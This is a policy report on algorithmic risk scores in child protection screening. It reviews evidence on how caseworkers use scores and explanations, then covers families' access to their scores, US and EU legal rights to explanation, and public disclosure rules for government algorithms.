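A caseworker can understand a score in several ways. She may know how the model works in general, for example that it uses past records to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years. She may know the reasons for one score, such as an earlier stay in foster care. Or she may know what information the model lacks, such as what the caller has just told the hotline. Training can cover how the model works and what it leaves out, but the reasons for a particular score have to appear beside it on the screen.

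### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

After Allegheny County launched its tool, a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. Certain database queries returned zeros when the true counts were higher, so the tool could overlook part of a family's history. Most of the errors were small. The county disclosed the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used it to see whether screeners followed wrong scores. They recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 reports that screeners had been free to investigate or close.

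Screeners often made the right choice when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the reports that the tool flagged for investigation by default, and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake.

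The tool gave screeners no reasons for its scores and did not show them the data it had used. But they had heard the call, could look up the family's correct records, and had learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this helped screeners a great deal, but are unsure what an explanation would have done. A screener who saw "no earlier reports" beside the name of a family with six might have spotted the error immediately, or she might have trusted the summary and never opened the file.

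The result is less impressive if screeners were reacting to the families rather than to the errors. Two years later, in a second paper called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) pointed out that the fault did not affect cases at random. It replaced real counts with zeros, so families whose scores were too low probably had more on file. A screener could have investigated such a family without noticing that the score was wrong.

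The second paper compared reports with the same correct score, adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the screener. Screeners still mostly avoided missing dangerous cases, but they tended somewhat to follow mistaken default flags, which they could override only with a supervisor's approval. Such a flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, and the investigations that followed were less likely to lead to services. Neither estimate met the researchers' strict test of statistical significance. If the effect is real, the approval rule may be part of the cause, and explaining the score would not remove that rule.

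### What screeners guessed about the tool

In a 2022 study, Anna Kawakami and colleagues examined how Allegheny's workers used the tool. The workers compared its score with what they knew about the family from other sources, and relied on it more or less depending on what they believed it could do. They knew that it predicted removals, not whether a child was safe now. Workers who know this have a good reason to depart from a score, even if they cannot explain how the model calculated it.

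Many of the workers' other beliefs about the tool were guesses, some based on rerunning it. The workers also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used it. A screener who worries about overriding too many scores may follow a score she thinks is wrong, even if she understands it well.

Hao-Fei Cheng, Kawakami and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. They estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points under the screeners and would have been 20 points under the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises this as workers reducing the tool's racial bias by overriding "erroneous decisions". That goes too far, because some of the overrides that narrowed the gap may have been mistakes that left children in danger.

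Fogliato and colleagues also found much smaller disparities in screeners' decisions than in the tool's recommendations. They found no significant change in the disparities in screeners' decisions from the period before the tool, although Rittenhouse and colleagues later found that the racial gap in investigations had narrowed. Both comparisons with the tool alone support leaving screeners free to disagree with it, but they are weak evidence that explanations help, because the screeners did not see the reasons for any score.

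### Displays that give reasons

*Sibyl* describes work with child welfare staff in Larimer County, Colorado, on a display meant to replace guessing about the reasons for a score, and reports two user studies. The most promising design showed how much each factor had raised or lowered the score in a particular case. These amounts can be exact for a regression, but Shapley explanations of more complex models are often approximate.

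The developers left it to future research to test whether the display changes decisions. Their work therefore shows that screeners can find reasons for a score useful, but not that the reasons make them better at choosing which families to investigate.

Experiments outside social work suggest that explanations can make people worse at catching a model's mistakes. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some people saw how the model calculated its estimate, and others saw only the estimate. Those who saw the workings of a model with few variables were better at predicting its estimates. But people who saw the workings were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In separate experiments, Gagan Bansal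 and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

These participants were not professionals and had little at stake. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that even trained screeners may treat an invented case differently from a real allegation. Still, the same thing could plausibly happen at a hotline. A screener might read that a score is high because of three recent reports and accept it because the explanation is true and sounds sensible, even though a former partner made all three reports during a custody dispute. Without the explanation, she might have opened the file and noticed who made them.

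### What caseworkers said about scores in Douglas County

Interviews depend on what workers remember and are willing to admit. Wildeman and his co-authors instead obtained transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen some teams to see a score from a new model.

All the caseworkers had three hours of training. The trainers told them that the score was based on past child welfare and benefits records, did not take the current report into account and did not require any particular decision. The county explained the model in general terms but did not give reasons for individual scores.

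Caseworkers seem to have learned little from the training. Some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the model used. The teams looked up parents' criminal records themselves and often talked as if the model had used them too, though it had not. A caseworker who thinks the model already counted a father's conviction may give that conviction too little weight.

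The teams looked at the score only after discussing the report and reaching a first view. If the score matched that view, they accepted it without question. They learned little from middling scores, and one caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen showed how often children with each score had entered foster care, which was less than 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. The caseworkers never discussed those percentages, although the figures would have made a 12 easier to interpret.

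When caseworkers disagreed with the score, they usually looked for faults in the model. They said it relied too much on old records, gave too much weight to a parent's drinking, or did not account for help a family was already getting. Some of these objections were correct. In one case, a mother had injured her child in a fight, and the score could not reflect this because the injury was in the new report. The remarks about drinking were guesses, since nobody knew how much weight the model gave it. A list of reasons would have settled that point, though a team determined to keep its decision could have found another objection.

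Wildeman and his co-authors found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, the team was about to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details when a score of 16 prompted a caseworker to bring up the child's cuts again. In the other, a score of 20 led the team to alert colleagues who were already looking into an earlier report about the same child. Overall, the researchers found no association between the scores and decisions to investigate.

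The transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. But the transcripts are good evidence that knowing a model's limits does not necessarily make people use it well. The caseworkers knew that the model ignored the current report, and they used this knowledge both to identify real gaps in a score and to dismiss scores they did not like.

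### A randomised trial in another Colorado county

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a more encouraging result from a randomised trial they ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children. The teams that decided which reports to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for about half of the households and no score for the rest. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

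The caseworkers knew what the model predicted and what kinds of records it used. Their training included examples of why they should not decide by the score alone. For instance, a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would score low, yet state law would require an investigation. Nobody explained why a particular score was high or low. The public can see the full list of variables the developers considered, but an agreement between the developers and the county keeps the variables in the final model secret.

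Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also slightly lower, by 0.05 standard deviations. The teams did not investigate more families overall, but they seem to have chosen better which ones to investigate, since investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the group without scores. Children whose reports the teams closed also had less trouble later.

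The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the margin of error for injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not the method of combining them. They found no clear effect on later reports or removals, although the trial was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals. They did not build the model, but their trial belongs to a research programme led by two of the people behind Allegheny's tool. The trial is still the best available evidence, because hospital records do not depend on the child protection agency's decisions.

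The teams' improvement did not come from following the scores, since they were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children than teams without scores were. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. The teams' notes offer some support for this. With a score available, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely by about the same amount to use words such as "prior", "new" and "immediate". The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

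These changes in wording are small, and the number itself may not have mattered much. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any score on the screen would have reminded a team to think about the family's past. They found that when a temporary fault kept a team from seeing a score it had tried to look up, the children fared no better than the comparison group, which suggests that the benefit came from seeing a score and not just from looking for one.

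Caseworkers appear to have made better decisions with a partly secret model and no reasons for individual scores, which counts against the claim that workers must understand a score to use it well. However, every team that saw a score had the same training and the same display, so the trial cannot show whether reasons would have helped further. The training on the model's limits may also have mattered more than anything on the screen.

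### Why the two Colorado counties may differ

The transcripts and the trial contradict each other less than they seem to. In both counties, scores had little connection with decisions. Wildeman and his co-authors took this to confirm that the scores seldom made caseworkers reconsider. In the larger trial, the connection was also weak but choices were better, apparently because the score changed what the teams discussed. Counting the decisions that visibly changed after someone read out a score would miss most of that effect.

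When the teams saw the score may also have mattered. In Douglas County, they had already formed a view by then, so they mostly used the score to check their decision. In the trial county, someone read the caller's account aloud and then looked up the score before the team deliberated, so the score could shape the discussion. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the counties differ in other ways.

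| Study | How the model works | Reasons for one score | What the model cannot see | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Not tested | Not shown | Screeners had the call and the correct records | Correct and incorrect scores |
| Cheng and colleagues | Not tested | Not shown | Screeners used their own knowledge of the case | Screeners' decisions and the tool's |
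| Kawakami and colleagues | Partly guessed | Not shown | Screeners compared the score with their own knowledge | Nothing; they studied workers' accounts and practices |
| *Sibyl* | Not the main focus | Shown | Not the main focus | Displays, but not their effect on decisions |
| Wildeman | Covered in training, often misunderstood | Not shown | Covered in training | Discussions of scores that agreed and disagreed with the team |
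| Grimon and Mills | Covered in training | Not shown | Covered in training | Households with and without a score |

### When to show a score, and to whom

Even if a score can distract or bias people, the Colorado trial is evidence against hiding it from those who choose which reports to investigate, because the group without scores did worse. The trial county did hide the score from investigators, as Allegheny does. That is sensible, since an investigator who expects danger may mistake an untidy kitchen for neglect, but none of these studies compared investigators who knew the score with those who did not.

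An agency could also delay the score until workers have recorded a first opinion. This protects their independent judgement and lets the agency check later whether the score changed it. Fogliato and colleagues report that experiments with this approach in other fields have had mixed results. The approach may also have a drawback, since caseworkers in Douglas County tended to defend a decision once they had committed to it. As a compromise, the agency could ask workers to list the main facts in the report before they see the score, and to decide only afterwards.

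Two other recent studies suggest that the effect of a score depends on who sees it and for how long. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who saw scores placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, gave more of them services, and had fewer later reports of maltreatment to deal with. There was no sign that racial gaps widened. These supervisors acted on high scores much more directly than the Colorado teams did, perhaps because their job was to decide which cases needed closer attention.

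Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county whose software could show the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Teams with access investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports, and the effect faded over time. The evidence is weaker than a trial's, because the researchers could not tell morning from afternoon meetings before the launch, and Vaithianathan helped to develop the model. Still, the fading is a warning to agencies that train staff once and expect the lesson to last. Fading is not inevitable, since the benefits in the Colorado trial were about the same for children who entered in each of its first three quarters.

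A county that already uses a score could test explanations fairly cheaply. It could show teams the score for every household and the reasons for a randomly chosen half, then compare the two groups on child injuries and on how often teams caught scores based on wrong records. The trial would be especially useful if the county also varied the training, since a clear reminder that the score does not take the new report into account may help more than a long list of factors.

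## What families are told and how they can challenge a score

Allegheny County's screeners can report a score that looks wrong through a function in the screening tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Families have no such function and could hardly use one, because the county does not tell them their scores.

### Which agencies share scores

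Under Allegheny's 2019 rules, only the call screener and the screening supervisor could see a score. Investigators and courts could not, though the department said it was considering a change. *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, 2022) reported that families and their lawyers still had no access three years later. On the county's current page about the tool, officials describe its purpose, developers and evaluations but mention no way for a family to see its score, so the policy has probably not changed.

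Oregon adapted Allegheny's approach for its own screening tool. Oregon DHS published an overview of how it developed the tool but did not give families their scores. The state said it would stop using the tool in 2022.

Larimer County, Colorado, was testing a similar model in 2022 and planned to share scores with families if it went ahead. Thad Paul, a manager there, told the Associated Press that it was "unethical not to share the score with families". The county apparently adopted the model, since Brodsky lists it among the Colorado counties that have put models into use, but it is unclear whether it shared the scores.

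Officials in Douglas County, Colorado, said they would give any family its score on request. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) explains that the county kept scores from its investigators, so a parent could ask for a score that the investigator on the case was not supposed to know. The offer helps only parents who know that a score exists. New York's agency did not tell families when its model flagged them.

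Federal officials could have required the agencies they fund to notify families. The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) lists "transparency and community trust" among the programme's objectives and calls for agencies to involve families in design and oversight. An agency could pursue both aims through public meetings without telling any parent about her own score. The Administration has since divided the programme's $6 million among ten jurisdictions, according to its *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*.

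### The reasons for withholding scores

Officials worry most about stigma, because some high scores will be wrong and people who see one may treat the family as dangerous. The ethicists who reviewed Allegheny's tool therefore recommended showing the score only to trained staff who needed it, and Douglas County adopted the same rule. Stigma is a good reason to keep scores from schools, landlords and perhaps investigators, but a much weaker reason to keep them from the family it would hurt. The exception is a family in conflict, where a father could use the score against the mother in a custody case. An agency might have to forbid that use when it releases the score.

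Parents may also misread the score. Bruce Noel, who oversaw Allegheny's call screeners, told the Associated Press that he was torn about sharing the score because the tool is so complex. A parent who reads "20 out of 20" could easily conclude that the county has decided to take her child. Officials in Illinois misread scores too, and the remedy for both groups is to state the probability behind the score. Parents could understand the same explanation that Northampton County's human services director gave county council members. The director said that a "very low" score meant roughly a 1% chance that a child would enter out-of-home care within a year, and that a "very high" score meant a 38% chance, according to *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*.

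Erin Dalton, the director of Allegheny's human services department, had a different objection: parents who knew their scores might avoid services they needed. That could happen, but secrecy can have the same effect. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who defends parents, said some of her clients had asked whether the system was watching them because they used public assistance, and she could not tell them. In the first version of Allegheny's tool, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Telling parents this would have reassured some of them. The current version does not use benefits records, and telling parents that would reassure more of them.

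### The reasons for sharing scores

Paul argued that the score concerned a family's own life and history, and that Larimer wanted to reduce the imbalance of power between families and the agency. Parents cannot refuse the scoring. Allegheny's ethicists thought the county did not need consent to score records it was already entitled to read, and Douglas County relied on their reasoning. If that is right, telling parents about the score is the main way left to involve them.

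Disclosure also has a practical benefit, because parents can find mistakes. In a survey after Allegheny's launch, nearly three quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they saw one frequently. The county's software links records that belong to the same person, but it can miss some, which leaves part of that person's history out of the score. Record-matching software can also attach a stranger's record to a family, but a mother who was shown somebody else's jail record under her name would notice the mistake immediately.

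A parent has no reason to point out a record that the county has missed, so sharing scores with parents would mostly correct scores that are too high. This bias is useful because it complements the reviews that follow a child's death, which mostly reveal scores that were too low.

A correction can also affect the next report. Allegheny recalculates the score as the underlying records change, and the model cannot use a report once the state has expunged it. In 2019 the county said the state could expunge unfounded reports after about 16 months, while founded ones stayed on file for more than five years. A parent who knew an old report was still raising her child's score would have a reason to check whether the state should have expunged it.

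Withholding scores from investigators makes it harder to be honest with families, because the person who meets the family may be unable to explain why she is there. Douglas County debated this at length. Some staff worried that if the allegation seemed minor and the score had tipped the decision, an investigator would not understand why the team had sent her. The county still withheld the score to protect investigators' judgement. Nico'Lee Biddle, a former contractor for Allegheny's agency, told the Associated Press that she could see the report and the decision to investigate but never the tool, and that officials dismissed her questions about why families had been referred.

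An agency can keep a family's score out of the investigation by explaining it separately from the visit. The investigator could give every family the same leaflet, explaining that the agency uses a model to help choose which reports to investigate. The screening office could then send the family its score and the reasons for it once the investigator has reached her findings, or give them to the family's lawyer earlier. This approach delays a parent's challenge to the score.

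Families are harder to notify when the agency closes a report about them without a visit. Under the first version of Allegheny's tool, screeners closed 59% of reports, and many of the families involved presumably never knew that anyone had called. A letter about the score would reveal the call, and an abusive parent might punish a child for it. For these families, the most the agency can safely do may be to post a general notice on its website and answer anyone who asks.

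### Whether a judge should see the score

Frank recalled that a judge once demanded to know a family's score and that Allegheny County resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. She also said that in about 2018 she heard a social worker discuss a mother's score in court. County officials said they could not imagine how that could happen. If Frank is right, the county failed to keep the score out of court, and the mother had to respond to a number she was not allowed to know.

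The county has a better argument for keeping the score from judges than it gave in that case. Its model predicts court-ordered removal. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services defends this choice of outcome by arguing that removal is reasonably independent of the agency, since a judge decides and every party has a lawyer. Showing judges the scores would undermine that defence, because a high score could help cause the removal it predicted, and the next version of the model would be trained on the result.

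Courts that never see a model's score still see other risk ratings. Colorado's caseworkers fill in standard safety and risk assessments by hand, and lawyers and others in the court system rely on them. Steffen's *Audit Finds Issues with Colorado’s Child Welfare Safety and Risk Assessment Tools* reports that independent auditors found caseworkers were applying these tools inconsistently. A parent's lawyer can at least question the caseworker who filled in the form. But there may be nobody in the courtroom who can explain how a model works, as the Wisconsin justices discovered when they asked both sides how COMPAS worked.

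It would make sense for the agency to give the score to the parent's lawyer but be barred from using it to prove that the child is in danger. The lawyer could then check the records and decide whether to mention the score. The disadvantage for the parent is that if her lawyer mentions a high score, the judge cannot easily forget it.

### What American law offers at each stage

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) is the starting point for challenging benefits decisions. New York had been stopping people's welfare payments and offering a hearing only afterwards. The court held that the state must first give notice of its reasons and let the person answer them in front of an impartial official, who must decide on the evidence presented there. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court let the government stop George Eldridge's disability payments before a hearing.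 He could submit written evidence first and have a full hearing later, and the court thought medical reports made mistakes less likely.

Like the rulings in Idaho and Arkansas, these cases help people whose benefits a formula has cut. They apply whether the formula made the decision or only advised an official, because the person lost the benefit either way. In Medicaid cases, federal rules also let people examine their case file before the hearing. But a score that only selects a claim for a fraud check does not itself cut benefits. If the check leads to a cut, the state has to explain the cut, but it can do so without saying why it picked the claim.

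A child protection case gives the family different rights as it proceeds.

When a hotline scores a report about a family, the parents probably have no constitutional right to be told. In *Hannah v. Larche* (1960), the Supreme Court held that a body that only gathers facts need not offer the people it investigates the protections of a trial. In 1984, the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission did not have to notify the targets of an investigation when it demanded evidence from others. The county's lawyer would argue that a screener likewise decides only to find out more. The argument would hold even if the score triggered the investigation automatically, because the constitutional question is what the family has lost, not how the agency chose the family.

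Investigators must tell parents what the allegations are when they arrive, because Congress made this a condition of federal child abuse grants to states. The condition does not cover the score, so a parent may hear about a dirty kitchen without learning that the agency would have closed the report if not for her history.

A parent can usually refuse to let the investigator in unless there is an emergency. In 2021 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Interest of Y.W.-B.* that a judge can order a home inspection only if the agency shows probable cause. A score alone would probably not be enough, because it describes what happened to families with similar records, not what happened in this home. An agency that relied on the score would also have to show it to the judge, which gives agencies a reason to leave it out.

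If the investigator finds that a parent abused or neglected a child, many states put the parent on a register that some employers check. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Valmonte v. Bane* (1994) that such a listing could deprive a person of liberty. It found the state's procedures inadequate partly because about 75% of the people who challenged their listings eventually succeeded. By the same reasoning, a risk model's error rate would matter in any legal challenge. But an internal score that no employer sees is unlikely to count as a similar loss of liberty, so the confidentiality that protects a family from stigma also weakens its legal claim to an explanation.

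If the agency asks a court to take the child, the parent gets a hearing and can seek documents from the agency through a process called discovery. The rules differ by state, but the parent's lawyer generally has to show that the documents bear on something the judge must decide. The agency can reply that the judge is deciding whether the child is safe now, and that the investigator never saw the score. The lawyer's best answer is that an error in the score may reveal an error in the file that everyone else relied on.

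A judge who is unsure can review the material privately. The Supreme Court approved this in *Pennsylvania v. Ritchie* (1987), where a father accused of sexually abusing his daughter wanted a child protection agency's file. The court let the trial judge review the file and release anything important to the defence, but did not let the father's lawyer search it. *Ritchie* was a criminal case, so a parent in family court could cite it only by analogy. Private review also works poorly for a score, because a judge reading alone may not recognise a mismatched record that the parent would spot.

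### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

European Union law focuses more on how an organisation reached its decision. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Article 15 gives people access to their personal data and, if Article 22 covers the decision, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

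A parent can ask a European agency for her score even if it only supported a caseworker's decision, because a score about an identifiable person is personal data. But the agency can argue that it does not have to explain the logic behind the score to her, because the caseworker made the decision. Governments can also restrict her right to the score by law, for instance to protect an investigation or another person.

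The EU's Court of Justice made it harder to argue that a score merely informs someone else's decision in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then turned down. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the customer would have to rely on a lender that didn't know how it was calculated.

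An agency that buys a proprietary risk model creates much the same gap. However, the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and few child protection scores have that much influence. Under the first version of Allegheny's tool, screeners investigated 61% of the reports that it marked for investigation by default and 31% of those it scored low. A European court might well decide that screeners who disagreed with the tool that often were not drawing strongly on it. The argument that scores amount to automated decision-making would be weaker still in the Colorado counties, where they had little connection with decisions.

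Northampton's procedure would be a harder case. When a screener there recommended closing a report, her supervisor ran it through the model and did not have to read the file if the score was between 1 and 8. The score therefore replaced a second human review. The child has the most to lose if a report is wrongly closed, and is very unlikely to ask for an explanation.

An investigation might also fall outside Article 22 if its effects on the family were too slight. The Dutch court that struck down the SyRI legislation thought even a risk report, which had no legal effect in itself, significantly affected the private life of the person it concerned. That reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an investigator's visit to a family.

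In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear and concise explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. It might be enough to tell her how much different data about her would have changed the result.

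Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access and decides how much she may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Under this ruling, a vendor can still keep its model's weights from a parent, but only if the authority or court agrees.

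Article 86 of the AI Act applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it covers decision support as well as decisions the machine makes alone. A person who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people that such a system is being used on them, even when it only assists with a decision. Both articles will matter more once the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

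The bigger uncertainty is which systems the Act covers. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services, and reducing or reclaiming them, but does not mention screening reports of child abuse. An agency could argue that an investigation is not a benefit or service, so the family has no right under Article 86. A parent whose home care hours were cut by a model would have a much stronger claim.

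### A notice for an invented family

None of these laws provides wording that an agency could copy. The letter below is from an imaginary Hartwell County to an imaginary parent, and its error rate comes from Northampton's figures for "very high" scores.

> Dear Ms Reyes, In March we received a report that your son Leo, who is seven, was often at home alone. We sent an investigator, who has now finished, and we are writing about a risk score we used before sending her. A computer model gave Leo a score of 19 out of 20, which a screener and her supervisor considered along with the report. We normally investigate when the score is 17 or more. The investigator did not see the score, and we did not use it to decide whether the report was true. The score estimates the chance that a child will enter care outside the home within a year. It does not show that you have harmed Leo. Of every 100 children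 with scores in the highest band, about 38 entered care within a year and about 62 did not. Three earlier reports about your household, in 2024 and 2025, and Leo's stay in foster care in 2022 raised his score the most. Without the three reports, it would have been 14. We used our own case files and county health records. Some of the records concern another adult, and we can discuss those only with your lawyer. You can have a free copy of your own records and Leo's. If a record is wrong or belongs to someone else, you can call 555-0140. If it is correct but misleading, you can add your explanation to the file. Within 30 days, someone outside the screening team will correct the record or tell you in writing why not. If we correct it, we will recalculate the score and tell you whether we would still have investigated.

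Ms Reyes needs the invitation to explain a misleading record because she cannot deny that the three reports were made, even if they all came from a hostile relative. She needs someone at the agency to consider who made them and why.

Secrecy would affect some parts of this letter much more than others. The effect depends largely on whether the vendor lets the agency change a record and rerun the model.

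| Part of the letter | Secret model that the agency can rerun | Secret model that returns only a score |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score and how they used it | Possible | Possible |
| What the score predicts | Possible if the vendor names the target outcome | Possible if the vendor names the target outcome |
| "About 38 of every 100" | Possible from past scores and outcomes | Possible from past scores and outcomes |
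| The records that counted | Partly, by changing one record at a time | Impossible; the agency knows only what it sent |
| The two main reasons | Partly, though tests can miss facts that matter only together | Impossible, unless the agency repeats reasons it cannot check |
| "Without the three reports, his score would have been 14" | Possible | Impossible |
| A new score after a correction | Possible | Only if the vendor agrees to produce one |

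An agency using a secret model can therefore still write more of the letter than critics of proprietary models might expect, provided that it can rerun the model. The sentence about a score of 14 may be the most useful one to Ms Reyes, and it is close to what the Court of Justice suggested could be enough. An agency can also write that sentence when the model is a random forest.

But Ms Reyes could not check the agency's explanation herself. If the model were open, her lawyer could hire a statistician to repeat the calculation and look for reasons the letter left out, but if it were secret, the lawyer would first have to persuade a court or regulator to order access. The Colorado county that ran the larger trial has agreed to keep its final list of variables secret, so it could write to a parent only about what might have counted against her.

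## What agencies must publish and what they can demand from vendors

A disclosure law might have overridden the Colorado county's agreement to keep its model's variables secret, or the county could have refused to sign the agreement. Several governments have adopted disclosure rules since 2019, but few of them apply to the local offices that screen reports of child abuse. Those offices depend mostly on the disclosure terms they write into their contracts with vendors.

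### What the disclosure rules require

| Rule | What the public gets | Whom it binds | Main gaps | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | A database entry with the system's purpose, basic logic and instructions, and a summary of the agency's impact assessment | Vendors and public agencies, for listed high-risk uses | Software that only applies rules written by people; child abuse screening is not on the list | Duties for benefits systems begin on December 2, 2027 |
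| **UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard** | A record of the tool's purpose, data, risks and role in decisions | Central government departments and some national bodies | Local councils; details exempt under freedom of information law | Government policy, not statute |
| **Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making** | An impact assessment for each system | Federal departments | Provinces; national security systems | In force since 2019, revised in 2025 |
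| **Dutch algorithm register** | An entry on the algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data and risks | National bodies, by agreement; councils can join | Some policing and defence uses | Running since 2022 without a general legal duty |
| **US budget office memo M-25-21** | A yearly inventory of AI uses | Federal agencies | States and counties; national security systems | In force since 2025 |
| **California's inventory law** | A yearly report on high-risk automated systems | State agencies | Counties | In force |

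The AI Act makes the heaviest demands on vendors. A company that sells a benefits model to a public agency will have to document what the model optimises, where its training data came from and how well it performed in tests. Regulators can read these documents, but they can demand the source code only if the documents and their own tests do not show whether the system complies. Everyone else can read the company's instructions for customers, which must state how accurate the system is. Such instructions might have prevented the confusion in Illinois, where caseworkers mistook a measure of similarity for a probability of death.

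The agency itself must assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assess its effects on people's rights before using it. The assessment covers who could be harmed, what kind of harm they could suffer, and how they can complain. The agency sends the results to a regulator and publishes only a summary. It also may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database, so managers have good reason to check the entry.

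It is too early to tell how well agencies will comply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties by 16 months, and the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply. The Act excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a program like the one that set home care hours in Arkansas.

Compliance with the older rules has been poor. Britain made its standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. Full compliance would still reveal little about child protection, because local councils run children's services in England and the standard does not require them to publish.

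Canada's directive suits risk scores better, because it covers systems that support a decision as well as those that make one. Officials assess each system with a questionnaire that places it at one of four impact levels, and systems at the higher levels need outside review and a human decision-maker. By spring 2024, federal departments had published fewer than 20 of these assessments, while a university project had counted about 300 automated tools across the government. Many of those tools made no decisions about individuals, so the gap overstates how often departments broke the rule. As in Britain, the national rules do not cover child protection, which Canada's provinces run.

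In 2024, the Dutch national audit office counted 433 AI systems at 70 government bodies and found only 5% of them in the register. In 2025, California reported that none of the nearly 200 bodies it had asked used a high-risk automated system. That is hard to believe, because in late 2020 the state's employment department relied on a vendor's fraud scores to stop payments on 1.1 million unemployment claims, more than half of which turned out to be legitimate.

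Agencies decide whether their own tools belong on these registers, as they do for New York City's annual lists. An outside auditor could catch many omissions by comparing a register with the government's payments to software companies, but would miss models that agencies build themselves.

American federal rules do not fill the gap, since the budget office's memo does not bind the states and counties that run child protection. States can still write their own rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his staff to draft a law overriding many state AI laws, but he exempted state rules on how governments buy and use AI.

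A 2019 Idaho law shows how far a state can go in requiring transparency. It covers the risk scores that courts use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. The public may inspect the records that developers used to build and validate such a tool, defendants may see the calculation behind their own scores, and nobody may cite trade secrecy to block evidence in a criminal case. The law does not apply to social services, and in 2023 Idaho's health department was still defending a secret assessment manual in court.

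### Spain's ruling on the BOSCO program

A citizen who finds nothing useful in a register can still ask for the program itself. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court upheld a request for BOSCO, the government program that decides which vulnerable households get a discount on their electricity bills. The nonprofit Civio had made the request seven years earlier. A power company enters the applicant's details, the program checks them against official records, and the company sees a green or red flag that it must follow, with no reasons given. Civio said it had found that BOSCO refused widows entitled to the discount and asked large families for consent that the law did not require.

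The ministry handed over a functional description and test cases but refused to release the source code, and two lower courts upheld the refusal. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) describes the government's warnings that attackers who knew the code could mine cryptocurrency on its systems or reach the tax agency's data.

In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's Tribunal Supremo (Supreme Court) held that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO. It rejected Civio's argument that the code worked like a regulation, which Spanish law leaves outside copyright. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and the judges thought those aims counted for much less when a government had written a program to carry out a public duty and was not competing in a market. If the state feared misuse, it could make Civio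 promise to keep the code confidential or not to reuse it.

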